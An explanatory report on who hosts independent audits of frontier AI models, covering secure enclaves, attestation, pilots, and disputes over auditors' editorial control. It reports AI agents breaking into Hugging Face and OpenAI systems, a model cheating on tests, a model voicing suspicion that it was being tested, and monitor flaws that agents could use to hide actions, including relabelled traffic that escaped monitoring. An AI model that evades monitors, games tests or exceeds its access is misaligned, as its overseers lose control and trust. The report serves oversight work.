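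Working inside the company makes it easier for an auditor to check whether the model has been changed, but harder to keep queries private. An assessor with access to the source code and checkpoints could, if the company agrees, compute hashes on its production systems and check how it routes prompts. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot in July and August. The researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anyone who works this way has to assume that the developer can read their tests.

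### How the three hosts compare

| Host | Who can read the test | Who could swap the model | How the host could show which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the next model | The developer, at any time | Let an embedded assessor compute hashes on the production system |
| Government institute | The institute | The developer before delivery, the institute afterwards | Compute the hash of its own copy and compare it with the developer's |
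| Neutral facility | The facility | The developer before delivery, the facility afterwards | Attach a signed hash to every result |

If the developer hosts the audit, it can read the auditor's queries, and it has the most to gain from doing so. It is also the only host that can change the model during an audit and deploy the changed version. But it has the easiest access to the production system, so it can give the best proof that the audited model is the deployed one.

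A government institute that tests its own copy of a model with its own staff doesn't have to show its prompts to anyone, which may be the only workable arrangement for classified tests. But this shifts the risk to the developer. Rajore and colleagues note that when the owner of a test also runs the model, others have to trust it to run the test correctly. If the institute made a mistake or wanted a particular result, its findings would be hard to contradict if nobody else could see the questions. Academic researchers whom the institute admits would also have to show it their tests. They may mind this less than showing them to the developer, since the institute doesn't train competing models, but some might hesitate if the institute also advises the regulator.

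A hash computed by the institute or a neutral facility proves only that its copy matches the file the developer claims to use. The developer could give the host one model and deploy another, or update the public model a week later. To rule this out, someone would have to check the developer's production system from time to time, whoever hosts the audit.

A neutral facility has no model of its own to improve and no test of its own to defend, but it sees both the developer's and the auditor's secrets. Rajore and colleagues describe a trusted third party that runs the model and the test unencrypted, and that both sides must trust to keep them private. A facility that served many auditors would accumulate secret tests alongside the weights of several companies' models. The tests would be far easier to steal than the weights, because 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens, at about four bytes a token, come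 to 20 megabytes, too little for a cap on outgoing data to stop.

Developers may also demand the facility's logs as a condition of supplying a model. When Fable 5 came out, customers who used it through Amazon's cloud had to let Amazon share their data with Anthropic, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Some had chosen Amazon's service to avoid such sharing. A facility that accepted this condition would expose auditors' queries to the developer, just as developer hosting does.

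The facility could instead keep the logs, investigate alerts itself and tell the developer only that it had blocked a request. Auditors could hold the keys to their stored records and open the relevant entries to an agreed reviewer if the software raised an alert. Auditors who refused would lose their access. This would protect only the stored records, because the machines would still have to read the prompts while the model was running. Protecting the live session would take hardware that hides the data from the machines' operator.

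## Encrypted hardware that hides the weights from the auditor and the queries from the host

A computer normally keeps the data it is working on unencrypted in memory, where an administrator can copy it. During an audit, that data includes the weights, the auditor's prompts and the activations. A secure enclave encrypts the memory, so the administrator can keep the machine running but sees only scrambled data. If the protection holds, a developer could load its weights onto someone else's machine without giving away a usable copy, and an auditor could run secret prompts on the developer's machine.

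### How an enclave encrypts its memory

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so outsiders can tell a genuine chip from a program that imitates one.

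Each time someone starts an enclave, the chip generates a new key to encrypt that enclave's memory. The chip decrypts data only when the processor needs them and encrypts the results before writing them back. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in the protected memory. An administrator who copies the memory or removes the disk gets only encrypted data.

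Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. On recent Nvidia chips, the GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU and between GPUs in the same machine (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). For AI chips without such a mode, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* considers linking them to an enclave on the main processor.

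### How an outsider checks what is running

Encryption alone doesn't help an auditor who can't see the machine. The host could claim that the enclave is on when it is off, or run a program inside it that copies every prompt to the developer. Attestation is meant to rule out both. The chip signs a report on the software it has loaded, and the auditor checks the report before sending anything. Trask and colleagues divide the process into measurement, reproducible builds and verification.

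The enclave measures its software during startup. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program, and each layer hashes the next before handing over control. The signed report includes these hashes, so if someone changes one line of the operating system, the report will contain a different hash.

An auditor can't interpret a hash without knowing which software produced it. The suppliers of the enclave's software therefore have to publish the source code and make sure that everyone who compiles it gets the same file, and hence the same hash. The auditor can then read the code, compile it and work out what the report should contain. Auditors who lack the skill can leave this to someone they trust. One honest person who compiles the code and publishes a different hash can expose a substitution.

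To verify the enclave, the auditor sends it a random number and asks for a report that includes the number, which proves that the host isn't replaying an old report. The auditor then checks the report's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and its hashes against the expected values. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup, and the auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection. Without this key in the report, the host could show the auditor a genuine report from one machine and receive the prompts on another.

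The software must also block administrator access after the attestation report. An administrator who could log in remotely could change the program while the auditor still relied on the old hashes. Enclaves therefore need an operating system modified to remove remote log-in and support for a keyboard, mouse or screen.

### How two parties approve code and release their data

Attestation lets one customer trust a machine that belongs to a cloud company, but an audit involves two parties who also distrust each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each checks that the enclave is running exactly that program and then uploads a balance.

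In an audit, the programs may also be secret. The developer's code for running the model reveals its architecture, and the auditor's code may reveal how the test works. Trask and colleagues point out that all this code is made up of small operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that nobody regards as secret. Each party may therefore black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. No function on the list can open a network connection or put data where another program would send it out, so the other party knows that the hidden parts can't leak its data.

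PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, organises the exchange in these steps:

1. One party rents a GPU enclave and starts it with PySyft inside. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
3. If the two sets of code have to fit together, each party can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
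4. Each party uploads its real model or questions, together with its code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs only what both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

The list of permitted functions prevents the code from sending data over the network, but it doesn't restrict what the result contains. This matters little if the result is a benchmark score, but an internals experiment may return activations, which a thief can use to solve for the weights. The enclave therefore also needs a limit on outgoing data.

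### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial with a leading AI company involved no secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. Staff from all three organisations described the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues). OpenMined says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial showed which features were still missing but did not reach its main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other.

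A year later, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, used attestation to create a public record of an audit. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the questions into an enclave, which runs the test, signs a statement that ties the hashes of all three to the score, and publishes it in a log that anyone can read. Later, the developer can run the model for customers in another enclave, which loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. This would show customers that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, which a hash computed on the audit machine alone can't do.

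Rounding the weights changes their hash, so the design also has an enclave do the rounding and sign a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the rounded version. Auditors could then test the smaller, rounded version and know which model it came from, but they would have to judge for themselves whether it behaves like the original.

The prototype ran a rounded version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPUs. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unrounded model on an ordinary GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, instead of eight minutes and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of this roughly 48-fold difference in cost comes from using a CPU, since the same model cost $2.61 on a CPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to have an overhead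 as low as fivefold, and later measurements suggest it would be lower still.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of double-blind AI evaluations. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights and without showing Google their prompts. One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

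In AVERI's test, the model ran on one Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud, in an enclave that used Intel's memory encryption. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time the technology had protected one organisation's secret model of this class and another's secret benchmark from each other. Their report describes the set-up but gives no scores, number of prompts or running time. Its estimate that encryption uses less than 5% of the computing comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and it reports no measurement from the trial.

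The trial provides little evidence about access to internals, because the evaluators read and scored only the model's answers. They could have done the same through an API if they had let Google see the questions. In principle, they could have run a probe on the activations inside the enclave, but the parties would then have needed rules on which numbers could leave the enclave.

AVERI also couldn't check all the code. Some of Google's own functions stayed hidden, so nobody could check them against the list of permitted functions, which AVERI knew and accepted. Avoiding this would have required Google to rebuild the model from functions in public software libraries, and the team decided that was too much work for the project. The operating system had a similar gap. Its source code is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but they can't reproduce an individual build because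 private signing keys go into it.

A larger weakness is that Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. The security of an enclave depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the customer. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Google didn't control everything, because Intel and Nvidia made the chips, but if it had been determined to read the prompts, it would have been best placed to try. The set-up protects much better against accidents, such as prompts that end up in a log and later in the training data.

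Google took little risk with its weights because they stayed in its own cloud. The trial therefore does not show whether a developer would trust an enclave enough to put a secret model on another organisation's machines.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how outsiders could study more than a model's answers without endangering security. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell worked, has since proposed an architecture for such audits. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the architecture would let an auditor capture activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to its input. Many large models consist partly of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process any given token, and the auditor could also study which ones the model uses.

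*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes the same combination of parts. Enclaves hide the weights and the audit. A standard interface, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, returns signals for analysis without exposing the parameters, and a controlled exit limits how much a thief could extract. The paper offers three ways to arrange the system, each distributing trust differently, to get as many developers as possible to take part, since a developer that rejects one arrangement might accept another. It rates the enclave technology as ready for production but says the interface still needs to be implemented and tested, and it proposes a small pilot facility.

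Pour Demain has since tested part of this on real machines, using vLLM-Lens, the UK institute's add-on for reading activations, to examine GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in confidential mode. GLM-5.1 is an open model, so the test put no secret at risk. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves, report that encryption added 33 to 38% overhead, well above the 5 to 7% they consider normal when a model simply answers customers.

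The extra slowdown comes from how the GPU gets its instructions. Generating one token takes hundreds of them. vLLM usually records the sequence once, and the GPU replays the recording for each new token. vLLM-Lens has to run its own code as each layer finishes, to copy out the activations, and a replay would skip that code. It therefore makes vLLM send the instructions one at a time, in what is called eager mode. This is slower on any machine, but encryption makes it worse because each instruction has to cross the encrypted connection to the GPU.

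McCann-Sayles and Verma give the following times in seconds. They list GLM-5.1's percentages separately, so the times appear to come from a second model, which they don't name. The last column, calculated from the others, compares each encrypted run with the fastest unencrypted one.

| How the model ran | Encryption off | Encryption on | Cost of encryption | Encrypted run against the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
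| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) | 1.1 times |
| Eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | 4.8 times |
| Eager mode with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) | 4.9 times |

Eager mode made this model 3.6 times slower (1.589 / 0.445) before any encryption. An auditor who reads activations in an enclave waits 1.72 seconds longer than a customer on an ordinary machine. Eager mode accounts for 1.12 seconds of this and encryption for 0.60. The headline figure of 33 to 38% is correct, but it leaves out the larger delay from eager mode.

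The vLLM-Lens developers found that reading activations slowed vLLM by only about 20%. They generated 1,000 answers in one job, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't say how many prompts they ran at once. Batch size may explain the difference, because the GPU needs roughly the same number of instructions for one prompt as for many, so a large batch spreads the delay over more prompts.

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers under study in eager mode and replaying the rest. Measurements by Asad and Grunseid allow a rough estimate of the time this could save. Their small test program imitates a 36-layer model and sends about 181 instructions per step. Encryption raised the time per step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds in eager mode, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds with a recording. The extra delay in eager mode is about 0.02 milliseconds per instruction, so an auditor who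 needed one layer, with five instructions, would add about 0.1 milliseconds, or 4% of the step. Real models are less regular than this program, and nobody has yet adapted vLLM-Lens to work this way.

Without such tools, encryption slows the model little. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that calculations inside the GPU hardly slow down and that the bottleneck is the traffic between the GPU and the main processor. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the overhead on that generation of chips, which includes the H100, below 7% for most queries. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of under 1% with one GPU, about 1.5% with four and about 3% with eight when the system was well configured. With a single GPU in eager mode, the overhead was 35 to 39%. Training on eight GPUs had an overhead of 10 to 13%, which would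 affect auditors who fine-tune the model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure and tested only its speed.

### Can the host break in?

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology is not secure enough to protect customers from a hostile administrator at the host who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who fear such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own machines. ANSSI points out that chip manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent, although a host has physical access by definition. Researchers have regularly broken the protections in the ten years since they appeared, sometimes extracting the secret keys.

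Some attacks need no access to the inside of the chip. A hostile host can interrupt an enclave after every instruction and infer what it is working on from its pattern of activity. If such an attack leaked 1 kilobyte a second (an invented rate), stealing 10,000 test prompts, or about 20 megabytes, would take less than six hours, while stealing the 744 gigabytes of GLM-5.1's weights would take more than 23 years. Slow leaks therefore threaten the auditor's queries far more than the developer's weights, unless the attacker obtains a key that unlocks the stored weights.

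ANSSI also considers it impossible, on current cloud services, to attest every step of a confidential virtual machine's startup. The cloud company often supplies the first piece of software and doesn't let customers review it. The chip doesn't measure memory that the enclave adds after starting, so the first programs must check everything that loads later. In Google's trial, the customers could review most of the operating system but couldn't reproduce the builds. ANSSI says customers with their own machines can already close these gaps, though doing so takes expert engineers. An institute or neutral facility that owned its hardware could therefore offer auditors better evidence than one that rented cloud machines.

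Trask and colleagues, who favor enclaves, argue that a host would need the manufacturer's help to defeat them, and that customers can judge whether the two have enough incentive to conspire. ANSSI's examples weaken this argument because they include several attacks that needed no help from the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that the lowest layers of firmware are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them from source. But they argue that every user of the chip gets the same firmware, so a host can't plant a special version for one victim, and that auditors can refuse machines with outdated versions.

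Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes it harder to fake a result but easier to steal the data, since breaking any one enclave is enough to leak it.

Supporters can also cite RAND, whose *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the technology as protecting data even when an attacker has compromised the operating system. Irregular notes that RAND's study of weight theft strongly recommends it for the two highest security levels. But RAND was considering how a developer can keep thieves out of its own systems, where the enclave adds to guards, isolated networks and other defences. ANSSI likewise recommends enclaves as an additional layer of defence. An auditor who wants to hide prompts from the developer, however, has to rely on the enclave against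 the owner of the building where it runs.

### Larger models and the work of approval

Google's trial used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, too small for the largest models. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limit, but the tests on GLM-5.1 and on B200 chips have since used eight GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would need at least two machines with eight H200s each. *vLLM-Lens* ran GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, across five machines without encryption. Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between encrypted machines to be harder to handle than traffic within one, but they didn't measure it. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of many machines next.

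Trask and colleagues hope to reduce the delays from code review and legal agreements with a standard procedure that is as simple for users as the padlock symbol in a web browser. For a benchmark, the parties can approve the code once and run it on thousands of questions, but an open-ended search through a model's internals would repeatedly need new approvals.

A standard interface like the one in Pour Demain's design could shorten this work. Both sides would review the interface once, and the auditor could then change prompts, layers and steering vectors without asking again. Only an unusual analysis would need another review. The developer could no longer check each request in advance, so it would probably insist on stricter limits on the results.

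Encryption can also make faults harder to find. Nvidia's confidential mode disables the tools that record GPU activity in detail, because they could leak protected data. An auditor whose experiment runs slowly will have less information to work out why.

### What changes for each host

| Host | What the host could read without an enclave | What the enclave makes harder | Main remaining weakness |
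|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The auditor's queries | Accidental leaks of the test into logs and training data | The developer controls the machines and could attack them |
| Government institute | The weights | Theft by the institute's staff or by intruders | The institute's own staff can no longer search the model freely |
| Neutral facility | Both | Theft of either by staff or intruders | Both sides depend on the facility's physical security |

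If the developer hosts the access, the enclave has to protect the queries from the developer, the party ANSSI trusts it least to resist. The enclave can still be useful, since contamination often happens by accident. It would do little for an embedded assessor working on the company's own devices, because the company could read the test before it reached the enclave.

The parties could avoid this by renting an enclave from a cloud company that belongs to neither side. If Google had run its trial on a competitor's cloud, AVERI would have had more reason to believe that Google couldn't read the prompts. But Google's weights, although encrypted, would then have been on a competitor's machines.

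A government institute that holds an unencrypted copy of the weights can search it without asking anyone. If the developer insists on an enclave, the institute's staff can run only code that the developer has approved. The weights are safer, but the institute loses most of the freedom that made its own copy valuable. Classified tests are harder still, because the developer would have to approve code whose purpose the institute may not be able to explain.

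A neutral facility probably gains the most from encrypted hardware. It has no obvious motive to attack its own enclaves, so the enclaves mainly have to stop dishonest employees and outside thieves, which is closer to the use that ANSSI recommends. Encryption would also make a store of several companies' models and many auditors' tests less attractive to steal. But the facility could no longer read requests to look for misuse or attempts to extract the weights, so the monitoring software would have to run inside the enclave, and both the developer and the auditor would have to approve it.

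No host can use enclaves to force a developer to be open. *From Models to Services* points out that a model provider's customers can't switch on an enclave or check its attestation unless the provider allows it. An auditor would likewise need the developer's cooperation to verify that the audited model is the public one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can run a commercial service with attestation and published software, but a developer would have to do this for all its customers before an auditor could rely on it.

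Using an enclave also doesn't determine who pays. Whoever starts an enclave can stop it, and ANSSI notes that any host can also shut down the machine. The chip then destroys the memory key, so the auditor loses everything that hasn't left the enclave, including data on the disk if its keys existed only in that memory. Before the audit starts, a developer can also block a test it dislikes by refusing to approve the code.

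## Who sets the auditor's scope, access and right to publish

An enclave may keep a developer from reading an auditor's prompts, but the developer can still refuse the test, and a contract can forbid the auditor to publish the result. Independence therefore depends on agreements and laws as well as hardware. An independent auditor can choose the question and the staff, get access to the people and systems needed to answer the question, publish the findings, and keep working after reporting unfavorable ones. An auditor may have only some of these freedoms. For example, a company might let an auditor ask any question and publish all the findings but supply only the finished model, so the auditor never learns why the model misbehaves.

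The table gives my best reading of who controls each freedom if no law or special contract changes the position.

| Freedom | Developer hosting | Government institute with its own copy | Neutral facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Developer and auditor, by negotiation | Institute, under the government's direction | Auditor, within the facility's rules |
| Choosing the staff | Auditor, often with the developer's approval | Institute | Auditor, after the facility's checks |
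| Reaching people and systems | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Publishing | Developer, through a confidentiality agreement | Government, within the terms of supply | Auditor, within the terms of supply |
| Continuing after bad findings | Developer | Institute, until it needs the next model | Facility, until the developer withdraws the model |

The third row is the same for every host because moving a copy of the weights to another building doesn't give an auditor access to the developer's engineers, training records or internal software.

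### Testing a finished model under a confidentiality agreement

In June 2026 the non-profit METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it remote access to the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

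OpenAI does not seem to have used this power to hide bad news. The published post says that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Readers can't see conclusions that a company has blocked, so one unflattering report is limited evidence about whether others were blocked.

Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a wider study. The participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR sent each developer a private report before writing the public one.

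A developer can also narrow an audit by allowing too little time for it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It had already reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

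More time with the finished model would not solve every problem. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and that a later model that appeared better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing a model before release cannot rule this out, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

### What auditors can learn only inside the developer

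In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators use a developer's internal systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the policy institute GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge some risks from the model alone, because those risks depend on how the company trains and uses its models.

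Their main example comes from the first such assessment, in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting to relabel an agent's traffic hid it from the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Unlimited access to Claude's activations would not have revealed it, because the fault was in the software around the model.

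The other main reason to work inside is to examine training. Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", which would cover checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, samples of the model's attempts at those tasks, and the developer's response to warning signs. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements from OpenAI's o3, which voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. A model might also scheme visibly halfway through training and then learn to phrase its reasoning innocently, so an auditor who received only the last checkpoint would see no sign of the scheming.

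Some of this material could go through a hosted interface. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can serve checkpoints remotely as easily as it serves a finished model, and an auditor could then compare the activations of successive versions. A developer could also copy its code and training tasks to an outside host, but the auditor would struggle to check that the copy matched the live system, and the developer would have to update it whenever engineers changed something. Staff are harder still to replace with an interface, because an engineer may mention a monitoring rule in conversation that the auditor wouldn't have known to request.

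Working on site may also be the safer way to give deep access. The developer can require auditors to use the developer's devices, keep them in a separate room and check any notes before they leave. Auditors will still remember what they see and hear. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. They note that evaluators bound by such a rule could pose less risk than the developer's employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

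Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The middle column lists the options from those that give auditors the least to those that give them the most, except where the options are meant to be combined.

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All of these, and other areas later |
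| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuous | Continuous |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event, unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Which terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
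| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No set procedure, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the company fails to act |

They would let the developer redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction affected the conclusions. They also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company stop the most damaging reports, which defeats the purpose of the evaluator's editorial control.

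### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents worked together and whether they tried to hide what they did. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The study was also limited to one incident, the Hugging Face attack. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called that attack one of 80 incidents that showed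 a loss of control, according to ITPro. If that allegation is right, the public can't learn from a study of one incident how typical it was.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They did not receive a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first, until the last visit. They reviewed about 1,300 in total, and the original selection made up 22% of these. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the rest, but the terms METR describes did not oblige it to.

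About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI deactivated that model after the incident, and the investigators couldn't run it. They could read what the agents had written but couldn't steer the model or train a probe on its activations to test whether the written reasoning left anything out. A developer that hosts access can prevent research on a model's internals by switching the model off, even if it does so for good safety reasons.

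OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators obtained a useful safeguard, a statement on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in public, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of the research model's training and use that might have helped outsiders judge why it behaved as it did.

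METR's researchers were also aware that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A clause on editorial control cannot remove that pressure, because it comes from the auditor's need to be invited back.

METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms for a separate pilot at OpenAI, a review of its monitoring system in July and August. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary, according to the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production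 safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. An auditor with a continuing right of access could have repeated the attacks to test the fixes.

### Anthropic, Faculty and the dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". In contract talks, however, both companies were still asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

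Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work until the two sides have established a relationship. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Under the terms of its monitoring pilot, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

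Anthropic has so far publicly chosen only one embedded evaluator, a new partner called Faculty, which is the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator under its rule for new firms, it keeps a right of approval over Faculty's reports. When Reuters reported on the talks, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

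Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Accenture helps other companies adopt Anthropic's products. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. They also ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

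Non-profit evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also houses staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Apollo Research does not let anyone with a financial interest in a company evaluate it. Such a rule is easier to apply to shares than to friendships or past jobs. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist, told NPR that some overlap is unavoidable because people with the necessary expertise will have met during their careers.

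The companies' main argument for control is that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators at work and forbidding evaluators at one developer to work at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but NPR was told that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. If a firm's best team had to choose one developer, it couldn't compare two companies in the same month. Applying the ban to individuals rather than whole firms would do less damage.

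Redaction is hard to police because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a training task rewarded a model for deceiving its graders. To convince readers, the evaluator has to describe the task, which the developer may consider a trade secret. If the developer removes the description, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. A detailed private report to a regulator would help, since the regulator could then check whether the evidence supports the published conclusion.

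### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. They differ a good deal in what they let each assessor do.

| Assessor | What it examines | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
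| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; probably a second test of monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published the most detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 person-days if all six work full time, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists access to relevant code, datasets, training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide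 or that would endanger security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad.

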